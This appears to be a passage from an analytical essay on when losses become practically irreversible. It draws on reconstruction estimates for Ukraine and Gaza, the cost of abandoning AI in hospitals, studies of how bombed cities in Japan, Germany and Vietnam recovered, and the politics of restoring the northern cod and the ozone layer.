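| Years needed at 5% of income, no growth | nearly 60 | more than 500 |
| Years needed at 5% of income, 10% growth | about 20 | about 42 |

The Gaza column is approximate, because UNCTAD states output in 2015 prices, and it makes recovery look easier than it is. By 2024 output had fallen to $362 million, so the needs were almost 200 times annual output. Output rose by more than 30 per cent in 2025, but according to the assessment this was not a meaningful recovery because the base was so low. Growth of 10 per cent a year for four decades would also be a sharp break with the past, since Gaza's economy grew by 1.1 per cent in total between 2007 and 2022.

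To pay for its recovery from its own income within the planned ten years, Ukraine would have to spend about a quarter of that income every year, even with 3 per cent growth. Any rebuilding it does now takes place during a war, and the estimated cost is still rising. *World Bank raises Ukraine's reconstruction needs estimate to $588 billion* gives the previous estimate, from February 2025, as $524 billion. The $64 billion increase between the two estimates is almost a third of a year's national income. Spending 5 per cent of national income on rebuilding over the same period would have provided about $10 billion, so the shortfall would still have grown.

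Outside aid makes recovery more affordable for Ukraine but does not guarantee it. The European Union's Ukraine Facility offers up to €50 billion for 2024 to 2027, or about €12.5 billion a year. UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) gives the ten-year needs in euros as over €500 billion, so the Facility equals about a quarter of the amount needed each year. But about two-thirds of the money is loans, which Ukraine will have to repay, and much of it funds the running of the state rather than reconstruction.

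Gaza depends almost entirely on outsiders. Foreign aid to the Palestinian government more than doubled in 2024, to $810.7 million, according to UNCTAD. If donors sent the same amount every year and all of it went to rebuilding Gaza, paying for the work would take 88 years. Only $130.3 million of the 2024 aid was for development, and the rest supported the government's budget. The entire Palestinian economy, including the West Bank, produced $13.7 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of what Gaza needs for rebuilding.

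The sum is small for the possible donors, at less than a fifth of one per cent of the combined annual income of the United States and the European Union. The people of Gaza could not come close to paying to reverse their losses, but donors easily could, so a forecast has to depend on what donors will do. In September 2026 the Board of Peace, the US-backed body overseeing the ceasefire plan, asked donors to support a six-month programme costing $2.45 billion, as reported in ABC News' *Trump's Board of Peace proposes $2.45 billion blueprint to begin Gaza reconstruction* (2026). The joint assessment had estimated the needs of the first eighteen months at $26.3 billion.

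Nearly a year after the ceasefire, reconstruction had not begun, and money was not the only obstacle. Hamas had kept its weapons, Israeli forces held about 60 per cent of the territory, and the planned international force had not arrived. No increase in s would remove those obstacles, although a settlement that removed them might also bring in donors who are holding back.

These estimates of C measure recovery needs, which differ from physical damage. The United Nations summary puts physical damage in Ukraine at $195.1 billion, a third of the stated needs. In Gaza, the damage is $35.2 billion, about half of the needs, which include emergency food, health care and cash assistance as well as buildings. ABC News reported the $35.2 billion as a cost on top of the $71.4 billion in needs, but in the assessment it is the value of what the war destroyed. The recovery period is also uncertain. The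 assessment's phases for Gaza end after five years, while the United Nations' *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment estimates $71.4 billion for recovery* (2026) spreads the same sum over a decade, which halves the annual burden.

Many bombed cities recovered sooner than the ratio of rebuilding costs to income would suggest, so a high ratio does not prove that a place will stay in ruins. But Gaza's ratio is so high that it cannot recover on its own income within any period its present inhabitants could plan for. Ukraine might be able to do so over several decades if the fighting stops.

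### What it costs to stop using AI

The reconstruction estimates count what people would have to spend, but for losses caused by AI, much of the cost of reversal is likely to be the benefits people would give up.

Suppose a group of hospitals starts using AI to read scans. After two years it saves $1 million a year, and it could return to unaided reading by rehiring a few radiologists for $2 million. After ten years the group reads three times as many scans, saves $12 million a year and has built those savings into its budget. Recruiting and training enough radiologists would now cost $20 million. Over the first five years, returning to unaided reading would cost the group a total of $7 million in the early case and $80 million in the later one. Forgone savings make up $60 million of the later figure, so an estimate that counted only recruitment and training would miss most of the cost.

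The forgone benefits grow because people give the system more tasks as it improves and reorganise around it, for instance by closing the reading rooms and shortening the training. They also come to rely on the extra output, so going back means either turning patients away or hiring far more radiologists than the hospitals ever had.

Across a whole economy, dependence on AI affects both the cost of reversal and the resources available to pay for it. If AI raises national income from 100 to 130, giving it up costs 30 a year, or 23 per cent of current income. If AI raises income to 200, giving it up costs 100 a year, or half of current income. The extra income that makes the country look better able to pay for a reversal comes from the system it would be abandoning. Diverting 5 per cent of income yields 10 a year before the reversal but only 5 afterwards, or less if the old ways of working have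 decayed in the meantime. Growth that comes from AI is therefore a poor reason to expect that people will later find it easier to give up AI.

This argument applies fully only to those who want to stop using AI altogether. Restoring an ability often costs less. If the hospitals wanted radiologists who could take over in an emergency, they might have them read a fifth of all scans unaided, which would cost roughly a fifth of the savings, or $2.4 million a year. A department that still does some of the work by hand can reverse course cheaply, as can a disarmed state that has kept a store of intact pits. Returning decisions from an AI system to officials may also cost less if they can take over the few that matter most and leave the routine ones to the system.

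Anyone forecasting whether a company will give up a profitable system has to count the profits it would lose as part of the cost of reversal, because they give the company a reason to refuse. Those profits do not excuse the refusal, particularly if they came from a loss that other people suffered.

Part of the cost also depends on whether competitors give up AI too. A hospital group that gives it up alone will have higher costs than its rivals and may lose patients to them. If a common rule required every hospital to give up AI, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so, and the remaining cost would be the savings that patients and taxpayers gave up.

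## Why bombed cities recovered quickly

Bombers wrecked dozens of Japanese and German cities in the Second World War. Within twenty years, many were close to their former rank among their country's cities, sooner than rebuilding costs relative to income would suggest.

The economist John Stuart Mill had explained such recoveries a century earlier, in *Principles of Political Economy with some of their Applications to Social Philosophy* (1848). He argued that countries recover quickly from invasions, earthquakes and floods because people are always using up their wealth and producing it again. Even without a war, the inhabitants would have eaten or worn out most of what an enemy burns, and had to replace it, within a few years. If a workshop's tools last five years and the owner replaces a fifth of them every year, the average tool is about half worn out. A fire that destroys them all therefore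 costs the owner only about half the price of a new set.

Mill thought the speed of recovery depends mainly on whether the country has lost its people. If the working population survives the attack and doesn't starve afterwards, it still has its land, skill and knowledge. Mill also expected the more durable buildings to survive with little damage, but in Hiroshima 70,147 of 76,327 buildings burned down or collapsed, wholly or in part, according to a city survey cited in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Q5 How severe were the economic losses following the atomic bombing*. Strategic bombing is therefore a harder test of his theory than the devastation he described.

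### How to test whether a shock was temporary

A city may suffer lasting damage from a war and still exceed its prewar population, because national population growth can make up for the loss. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, therefore looked at each city's share of the national population. They used censuses up to 1965 to follow 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925.

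In their model, a city has a normal share, and shocks push it above or below that level. A fraction ρ of each shock persists into the next period. If ρ is 1 the shock is permanent, and if ρ is 0 it has disappeared by the next period. It follows that

growth in share after the war = (ρ − 1) × wartime change in share caused by the shock + other influences

where both changes are in logarithms. The test consists of estimating the coefficient (ρ − 1). Suppose bombing cuts a city's share of the national population from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. With a coefficient of −1, post-war growth exactly offsets the wartime loss and the share typically returns to 1 per cent. With −0.5 it gets about halfway back, to 0.9 per cent. With 0 it stays at 0.8 per cent, and later growth has nothing to do with the damage.

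A city's share could change during the war for reasons other than bombing, such as growth that was already under way. Davis and Weinstein therefore used only the part of the change they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head. The two measures together explain about 41 per cent of the variation in wartime growth, and destroyed buildings account for most of that.

The comparison also requires cities with similar prospects but different levels of damage. American bombers attacked 66 cities, where they destroyed almost half of all buildings and killed about 300,000 people. About 80 per cent of the cities in the sample had almost no damage, often for reasons unrelated to their economies. American planners spared Kyoto because they thought destroying it might stiffen Japanese resistance. Sapporo was largely out of range. The crew that bombed Nagasaki had meant to bomb Kokura,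 but cloud hid it.

### Japan and the two Germanies

Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2003), in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, applied the same test to 103 German cities. The larger ones had lost an average of 40 per cent of their homes. Brakman and colleagues used housing losses rather than deaths to isolate the effect of the war, because in many cities a disproportionate share of the dead were prisoners, refugees and foreign workers, whom the authorities often kept out of the shelters. They estimated the effect separately for West and East Germany, which became two states in 1949.

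| Cities | Recovery measured to | Coefficient | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, ignoring pre-war growth | 1960 | −1.05 | all |
| Japan, allowing for pre-war growth | 1960 | −0.76 | about three-quarters |
| Japan, allowing for pre-war growth | 1965 | −1.03 | all |
| West Germany | 1950 | −0.42 | about two-fifths |
| West Germany | 1963 | −0.52 | about half |
| East Germany | 1964 | 0.00 | none |

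The second and third rows are the better guide to Japan, because the first row would count the continuation of earlier growth as recovery if the Americans happened to bomb fast-growing cities more heavily. The margin of error on the 1965 estimate allows for a true figure as low as about 70 per cent, but the data still clearly rule out a permanent loss for the typical Japanese city.

Most bombed cities may have recovered their populations because residents who had fled came home. In the 144 cities with any deaths, on average only about 1 per cent of residents died. But returning survivors could not have restored the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 per cent and 8.5 per cent of residents respectively. People also had reasons to live elsewhere, since other Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and there were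 cities of similar size nearby. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima somewhat more slowly. Davis and Weinstein read this from a chart of the two populations, which is weaker evidence than the regression but hard to explain away. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, they found that a city typically recovered even the particular industries it had before the bombing.

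Half of the effect of bombing in West Germany remained after seventeen years, although Brakman and colleagues call the effect temporary. Most of the recovery they measured had taken place by 1950. The typical damaged city would have missed a fifteen-year deadline for a full return to its pre-war share.

In East Germany the damaged cities did not catch up at all. The estimate covers only 21 of them, but a simpler count shows a similar pattern. In West Germany, 30 per cent of cities had at least as many people in 1946 as in 1939, and 90 per cent did by 1960. In East Germany, the share was about 40 per cent in 1946 and hardly changed afterwards.

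The same air campaign had hit both groups of cities, so the contrast probably has more to do with what happened after the war. Between 1950 and 1961, West Germany built 3.1 million homes and East Germany 0.5 million, almost three times as many per head in the West. The East German government put its scarce investment into industry and new towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt, and the ruling party let the old city centres decay as relics of a Germany it wanted to be rid of. Much property also formally belonged to owners who had left for the West. Nobody had much reason to rebuild, so the loss persisted even though people could have reversed it.

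### Poverty in Vietnam

Japan and West Germany had industrial economies to rebuild with. A poorer country might fall into a *poverty trap*, in which people have lost so much that they cannot save enough to replace it. Standard growth theory instead predicts that a damaged region will catch up if the people who use its capital have survived. Because capital is scarce, each new tool or road adds more to output than it did before the damage, so investment pays well.

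Miguel and Roland (2010), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, tested these predictions across 584 Vietnamese districts. American forces dropped more than 7.6 million tons of munitions on Indochina, over three times what the US Air Force used in the Second World War. About 70 per cent of the munitions dropped on Vietnam landed in a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Vietnam was among the world's fifteen poorest countries when the war ended.

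The Americans did not choose their targets at random, so a district's prospects could have influenced both how heavily it was bombed and how poor it later became. To isolate the effect of the bombing, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the former border between North and South Vietnam, where the fighting was heaviest. Foreign powers negotiated that line in 1954 and could as easily have chosen the 16th or the 18th.

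Miguel and Roland estimate that the average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, when the national rate was 41 per cent. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. They also found no lasting harm to literacy or population density, and homes in heavily bombed districts were more likely to have electricity. The heavily bombed provinces seem to have been slightly poorer than the rest in 1992–93, but their consumption then grew faster, and the gap had closed by 2002. Poverty remained high in Quang Tri, and Miguel and Roland allow that bombing as heavy as it was there may have lasting effects. These figures come from the original article and are not final, because a later corrigendum, included in the replication archive *The long-run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, corrects the mapped locations of districts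 and re-estimates the results.

The study compares districts with one another, so it can't show what the war cost Vietnam as a whole. If lightly bombed provinces paid to rebuild the others, the gap between them would close while everyone stayed poorer than they would have been without the war. Average income in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, although the two countries differed in many other ways. The Japanese and German studies have the same limitation because they measure shares of a national total, which always add up to the same sum.

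Miguel and Roland also point out that countries that recover well are more likely to collect the statistics such a study needs. Nobody can run the same regression where the state has collapsed, as in Somalia. The published evidence may therefore make recovery look more common than it is.

Laos is a less encouraging case. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021), a study of the American bombing there, concludes that its legacy has held back the country's growth and its shift out of farming. Unexploded bombs may be part of the reason, because they continue the damage long after the last raid by injuring people and keeping land out of use.

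### What brought people back

Davis and Weinstein prefer to explain the recovery by location. A harbour or a wide plain is as useful after an air raid as before it. The same regions of Japan have been crowded for centuries, which supports this view. Regional rankings by population density in 1600 and 1998 had a correlation of 0.83, although the population grew about tenfold between those years.

If location matters this much, a city should suffer when its location gets worse, even if its buildings are intact. *The Costs of Remoteness* (Redding and Sturm, 2006) found that after the division of Germany, West German cities near the new border grew much more slowly than other West German cities. The evidence points to the loss of nearby markets as the cause.

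A good location does not rebuild a city by itself, as East Germany showed. The second explanation, Mill's, is that most of the people and their know-how had survived. A Japanese research project summarised in KAKEN's *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* found that light industries such as food processing led Hiroshima's early recovery, while heavy industry did not re-establish itself until the mid-1950s. That fits Mill's account, since restarting a small food business takes much less equipment than restarting a shipyard. But many of the people in Hiroshima with know-how had died, so newcomers must have brought some of what the city needed.

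Roads and property rights also survived in many places. Japan's ground transport was largely undamaged after the war, so by 1947 people who had fled could return if they found homes and work. In West Germany, as Brakman and colleagues note, secure ownership and working banks encouraged people to rebuild. A family that owns a plot in a ruined street has a reason to build there rather than elsewhere, and so do its neighbours. None of the three studies measures how much this mattered. East German cities lacked secure ownership, but they also lacked a market economy, large numbers of new arrivals and a government that wanted to restore the old centres, so comparing them with West German cities cannot separate these causes.

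### Expecting others to return

The recovery of Hiroshima's city centre is difficult to explain by location alone. The bomb exploded close to the centre and destroyed nearly every building within two kilometres, while the outskirts suffered less. According to Hsu (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a commentary on research by Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi, the city's population fell from about 350,000 to 136,518, and the outskirts gained people immediately after the attack. Shops and offices could have stayed on the outskirts.

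For *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024), Takeda and Yamagishi digitised block-by-block records of where people in Hiroshima lived and worked. They found that the old pattern, with a dense centre, had returned within five years. In their model, people look ahead when choosing where to live and work, and density itself makes a place more productive and more pleasant. The model reproduces the recovery, but it also has a stable outcome in which the centre never recovers. They suggest that people's expectations may have determined which outcome occurred.

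Suppose reopening a shop in the ruined centre costs $10,000, and the shop will earn $25,000 if all the other traders return, or proportionally less if only some do. Reopening is profitable if more than 40 per cent of the others return. A trader who expects everyone to return will reopen to make a $15,000 profit, while one who expects nobody else to return will stay away to avoid losing $10,000. Either expectation comes true if enough traders share it, even though the streets and the traders' skills are the same in both cases.

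This weakens one of Davis and Weinstein's conclusions. They took the return of Japanese cities to their old sizes as evidence that a city can't settle at more than one size. But a city that could settle at several sizes may still return to its old one, because that is what people are most likely to expect. Since expectations matter, a forecast that a loss is irreversible can also affect the outcome. If a government announces that a district is finished, traders who might have gone back have a reason not to.

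The war's end helped cities recover. As the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour observed in *temporary and permanent shocks* (2011), the bombing of a German city did not lead people to expect that it would be bombed again. By contrast, a family thinking of rebuilding on a fault line or a flood plain has to consider that it could lose its home again. So does a family in Ukraine while missiles are still falling, even if it has the money to rebuild.

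### How much government aid mattered

In Japan, reconstruction spending had a small effect on which cities grew. Davis and Weinstein estimate that a large increase in spending (one standard deviation) made a city 2.2 per cent bigger in 1960. Reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of the post-war growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by between 55 and 96 per cent. The four cities that received the most per head were small northern cities that the Americans had never targeted.

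West German cities that received more support grew more slowly. Brakman and colleagues attribute this to the funding formula, which favoured large cities and those that had taken in many refugees. The refugees had mostly gone to less damaged places, where housing was still available.

These results show that governments did little to steer recovery towards the worst-hit cities, but the cities may still have needed public money to recover. Davis and Weinstein leave out food aid, income support and most industrial subsidies because these went to the whole country. In West Germany, public funds paid for more than half of housing reconstruction in the 1950s. In Vietnam, the state did favour damaged areas, and in 1985 the more heavily bombed provinces received 50 per cent more state investment per head than the others. Miguel and Roland think this redistribution may have kept those provinces out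 of a poverty trap. Aid probably matters most where people are too poor to start rebuilding on their own.

### Evidence of lasting effects

Later research on Germany suggests that a city's recovery may depend on the size of the shock. A city with only one normal size should recover from a large shock as fully as from a small one. A city with two may recover from small shocks, but a shock that pushes it past some threshold will leave it at the other size. In *Looking for multiple equilibria when geography matters*, Bosker, Brakman and colleagues (2007) tested for such thresholds, accounting for how nearby cities affect one another, and found some evidence for them. Some of these researchers had earlier called the West German shock temporary.

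Changes in a region's economy can also be mistaken for effects of the war. A coal city might have shrunk after the war even without being bombed, and a simple comparison would count that decline as an effect of the bombing. Nguyen, Brakman and colleagues, in *Mean Reversion of the German City System After the WWII Bombing* (2024), therefore compared each damaged West German city with a weighted mix of other places. They used this mix to try to estimate the counterfactual baseline, how the city would have developed without the bombing, which the earlier studies only approximate.

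Damage can also last within a city whose total population has recovered. In *Neighborhood Effects*, Redding and Sturm (2024) matched building-by-building records of bomb damage in London to property values and the social make-up of areas. They found strong neighbourhood effects, meaning that the kind of people who live nearby changes how attractive a place is and who moves there next. Destruction that changed who lived on a street therefore affected the surrounding streets too, and these effects contribute substantially to differences between parts of London. Hiroshima's centre regained its density, but density figures would not show this kind of change.

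### What a population count leaves out

In a regression on population, a newcomer offsets a death. Air raids killed about 410,000 people in Germany, and the 11 to 14 million refugees who arrived after the war more than offset that number. By this measure, a city could recover fully even if none of its former inhabitants lived there. This partly happened in Warsaw, where new residents took the place of the murdered Jewish community. Hiroshima's population returned to its growth trend, but its dead remain a strictly irreversible loss.

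Measures of survivors' welfare are better but still incomplete. In Vietnam, people born in the 1960s and 1970s are shorter on average in the heavily bombed regions. For those born in the 1960s, the difference is about half a centimetre at the average level of bombing. Miguel and Roland treat this cautiously because older people in the same regions are also somewhat shorter. Disability rates also appear to have been somewhat higher in heavily bombed provinces in 2002, by which time consumption there had caught up.

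The bombing studies are good evidence that a society can replace its buildings and equipment and regain its population size within about twenty years, even after enormous destruction. This evidence applies where the attacks have stopped, most of the country's skilled people are alive, the place is still worth living in, and either the owners or the state want to rebuild. Gaza does not yet meet all of these conditions, and East Germany did not meet the last one for decades. The studies provide little evidence about whether a particular community, street or building will return, and none about whether the country as a whole ends up as rich as it would have been without the bombing.

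Bombed cities are also a poor guide to deskilling, which removes people's skills but leaves buildings and equipment intact. If an AI-assisted attack destroyed a hospital's scanners, the radiologists could go back to work once the hospital replaced them. But new scanners would not help if the radiologists had forgotten how to read scans unaided, because the hospital would have lost the skill that Mill expected survivors to use in rebuilding.

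## Restoration time compared with electoral and generational horizons

Japan's bombed cities typically regained their old rank within about twenty years, so people who began rebuilding them in their thirties could expect to see the result before they retired. Other losses take much longer to repair, so a government that starts the work asks today's voters to pay for something a later government will deliver.

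The second criterion compares *restoration time* with the *political horizon*. Restoration time runs from the start of a serious attempt until conditions reach the chosen baseline. The political horizon is the period over which those in power, or their voters, give weight to results. A loss tends to become permanent when the people who must pay for restoration will leave office or stop caring about the outcome before it is finished. Restoration time includes both the years needed to raise the money and delays that money cannot shorten, such as the seven or so years a northern cod takes to reach spawning age.

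### Four horizons

The lengths in this table are rough and differ between countries.

| Horizon | Length | What changes if restoration takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral term | 4–5 years | The government that paid cannot show voters the result at the next election |
| Political career | about 20 years | The politicians who began the work are no longer there to defend it |
| Generation | 25–30 years | About half of all voters were children or unborn when the loss happened |
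| Living memory | about 80 years | Almost nobody alive remembers what was lost |

The Japanese cities took longer than an electoral term to recover, but not much longer than a political career. Canada's northern cod took more than a generation, even by a lenient measure of recovery. The ozone layer over Antarctica will probably take almost the full span of living memory.

### Thresholds already in use

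Some official definitions of lasting damage include a time limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest", which the user has to choose. On this definition, the damage to Antarctic ozone is irreversible over twenty years but reversible over two hundred. The definition counts only natural recovery, so for a lost craft or institution the user has to substitute the time people would need to restore it.

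Global Tipping Points (2023) describes many tipping points as irreversible on timescales that matter to today's decision-makers. If the Amazon rainforest turned into something like a savannah, the forest would not return for several centuries, even if temperatures fell back to current levels. That is longer than any of the four horizons.

The Food and Agriculture Organization's *International Guidelines for the Management of Deep-Sea Fisheries in the High Seas* (2008) are meant to help states prevent serious harm to vulnerable seabed habitats. Under the guidelines, an impact is temporary if the ecosystem can recover within an acceptable time, which states should set case by case "in the order of 5-20 years". The range takes account of the biology of deep-sea species, so there is no reason to expect it to suit a profession or a court system. But it is a useful precedent because it limits how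 long an official can call damage temporary.

Under the guidelines, states should also treat an impact as more than temporary if the expected interval between disturbances is shorter than the recovery time. For example, trawling a patch of seabed every five years does lasting harm to a habitat that needs ten years to recover, even though the habitat would recover from a single pass.

This rule fits AI well, because new systems arrive every few months and each may disrupt the same occupations. Suppose a new generation of AI makes the skills of 30 per cent of a region's skilled workers obsolete, and local colleges can retrain 5 per cent of the original workforce each year. After one such shock, the region recovers in six years. If a similar shock hits 30 per cent of the remaining skilled workers every three years, the colleges never catch up. The skilled workforce falls to 70 per cent of its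 original size, climbs to 85, drops to about 60, and eventually swings between 35 and 50 per cent. An assessor who studied each shock separately would call every one temporary. Assessors should therefore judge retraining programmes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its recovery measures, against the expected interval between shocks as well as the size of each one.

### What voters reward

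Political scientists often assume that elected governments neglect the long term because voters do. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compared each county's votes in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters there, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

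Increasing disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single electoral cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

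Voters in the study ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so the results do not show that voters are short-sighted, despite the study's title. Voters also ignored relief spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, and rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Even a quick restoration may therefore win no votes, because a restored wetland or training college benefits many people a little and pays no one directly.

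Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. The sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting prevention, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it.

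People prefer benefits to arrive sooner. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe an experiment on Social Security, the American public pension system. They told all participants about a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid a funding crisis later. Some read that the crisis was five years away, others forty. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher among those told five years.

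The most likely explanation is that people doubted politicians would deliver the promised benefits. The delay made a difference only to people who had little trust in government, and it mattered much less to participants who had read that the reform would be easy to carry out. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people placed a low value on the future or worried about dying before the benefits came. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an early draft of the study, explains why it is reasonable to doubt politicians' promises. A government that saves money for a distant purpose leaves a fund that its successors will be tempted to spend on other things, and a longer wait means more successors.

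People do not seem to treat their own death as a cut-off either. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of imaginary life-saving policies. Participants were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if it would save lives shortly after their death instead of during their lifetime, and 14 points less likely if it would save them long after. This looks like a steady decline, with no sharp drop at death. The number of lives saved affected their choices much more than the timing did.

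These experiments tested attitudes to hypothetical policies, and real taxes may make people less patient. But if mistrust is a large part of the problem, a government can build support for longer-term policies by making its promises harder to break. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money would go into a trust fund reserved by law for that purpose.

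### Northern cod

On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador for two years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) says the closure would allow the spawning stock to return quickly to its long-term average and inshore fishing to resume in the spring of 1994. The spawning stock, meaning fish old enough to spawn, was then at about 10 per cent of that average. Some cod aged five and six remained, and they would reach spawning age during the closure if nobody caught them.

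A two-year moratorium was politically convenient, but the scientific advice did not support that length. The government's advisers could not tell whether the recent rise in cod deaths would continue, and had declined to make any projection beyond 1992. Nearly 30,000 people in the province lost their jobs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The government immediately offered those affected $225 a week, the kind of direct payment that Healy and Malhotra found voters reward. That government had lost office in an election by the spring of 1994, when the fishery was supposed to reopen.

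The northern cod moratorium lasted 32 years, under six prime ministers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) shows that the stock kept falling until 1995. At the worst point, between 1992 and 1994, cod aged five and over were dying from causes other than fishing at a rate of more than 90 per cent a year. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991 and have still not returned to their earlier numbers.

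Governments did not keep the fishery fully closed. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years, and officials reopened a commercial fishery in 1998 and closed it again about four years later. The biologist Jeffrey Hutchings told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the lack of a recovery target had contributed to this, and that making decisions without targets risks preventing recovery. The department worked on a rebuilding plan from 2013 to December 2020. When the plan appeared, Hutchings complained to The Narwhal that it still lacked actions, targets and timelines.

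In June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ended the cod moratorium and set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. Officials had advised the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, to keep the existing small-scale fishery and its 13,000-tonne limit (Dean-Simmons, 2024, *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal*). Political advisers in her office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory" (National Fisherman, *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*). The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

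The department estimates that the spawning stock has grown since the reopening, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and gives a 70 per cent chance that it is now in the "healthy zone", the best of three official categories. But the department has lowered the thresholds for these categories over time, and it warns that the stock's status has therefore improved more than the growth in fish alone would justify. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, expects the latest decisions to raise the total catch by about 55 per cent. The department projects that a 50 per cent increase would give the stock a 44 per cent chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 36 per cent if the catch stayed the same and 21 per cent with no fishing.

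Whether the cod loss was practically irreversible depends on how long one allows for recovery. In 2012, at the twenty-year limit in the deep-sea guidelines, the stock was still in the worst official category. After 34 years it had probably left that category. The fishery has recovered much less than the stock. Boats landed about 28,000 tonnes in 2025, some 3.5 per cent of the 1968 peak, although that peak was more than the stock could sustain. Many people with ties to fishing have moved away, and Canadian Geographic describes younger people who know cod fishing only from stories.

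Politics is probably not the main reason the cod took so long to recover. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of older cod a year and natural causes have killed many more, so even a perfectly patient government might have waited almost as long. But because Canada sets the cod quota in one-year plans, the government has had many chances to stop waiting. Each year a minister has to decide again whether to hold back, with fishing communities asking for more and no guarantee that restraint will produce results before the next election.

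### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is taking even longer to repair. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in it over Antarctica every spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and soon tightened this to a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

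In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Counting from 1987, when the Montreal Protocol was signed, the restoration times are 53, 58 and 79 years. The United States joined the protocol under Ronald Reagan, and none of the six presidents since then has withdrawn from it.

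The protocol's rules help explain this. It has no expiry date, so a government that does nothing remains bound by it. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and would face a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals with every member. The members can also speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without each parliament having to ratify the change. They have used this power to revise their first plan as the science improved.

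The yearly cost is also low. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, or roughly 25 cents a year for each person in the donor countries. Companies also paid to redesign their products, but mostly in the early years. Once they had invested in substitutes, they had a commercial reason to defend the ban.

Progress is largely automatic as well. The IPCC notes that only sunlight in the stratosphere removes CFC-11, one of the main ozone-depleting gases. It breaks down about 2 per cent of what remains each year, so half is gone after about 36 years, and no government has to fund this. Governments only have to prevent new emissions and check that they have stopped. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, which pointed to illegal production. Later studies traced much of it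 to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

The ozone layer was an easier problem than cod. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and chemists could predict the ozone layer's recovery much better than biologists could predict the cod's. Two cases cannot show how much the rules alone contributed. But restoring the ozone layer takes longer and has had steadier political support, which is hard to explain if long projects fail because of their length.

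### How often people must decide again

The number of times officials have to renew a restoration can matter more than how long it takes. If they have to renew it n times, and the chance of renewal is p each time, the chance that it runs to the end without a break is pⁿ. The table assumes that p is 90 per cent.

| Restoration time | Officials must renew it | Renewals needed | Chance of no interruption |
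|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | every year | 29 | 5% |
| 30 years | every 4 years | 7 | 48% |
| 80 years | every 20 years | 3 | 73% |

The 80-year effort is far more likely to run without a break than a 30-year effort that must be renewed every year. The 30-year effort would need about a 98 per cent chance of renewal each time to have even odds of lasting the full thirty years.

In practice, decisions to continue a programme are not independent. A programme that has survived ten budgets has probably gained supporters, while one that shows no results may lose them. An interruption doesn't always end the effort. Canada, for example, reopened its cod fishery in 1998 but later closed it again. Length still matters, because a longer effort will go through more recessions and wars. An assessor should nevertheless ask how many times someone will have to choose to continue, and what happens if nobody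 decides.

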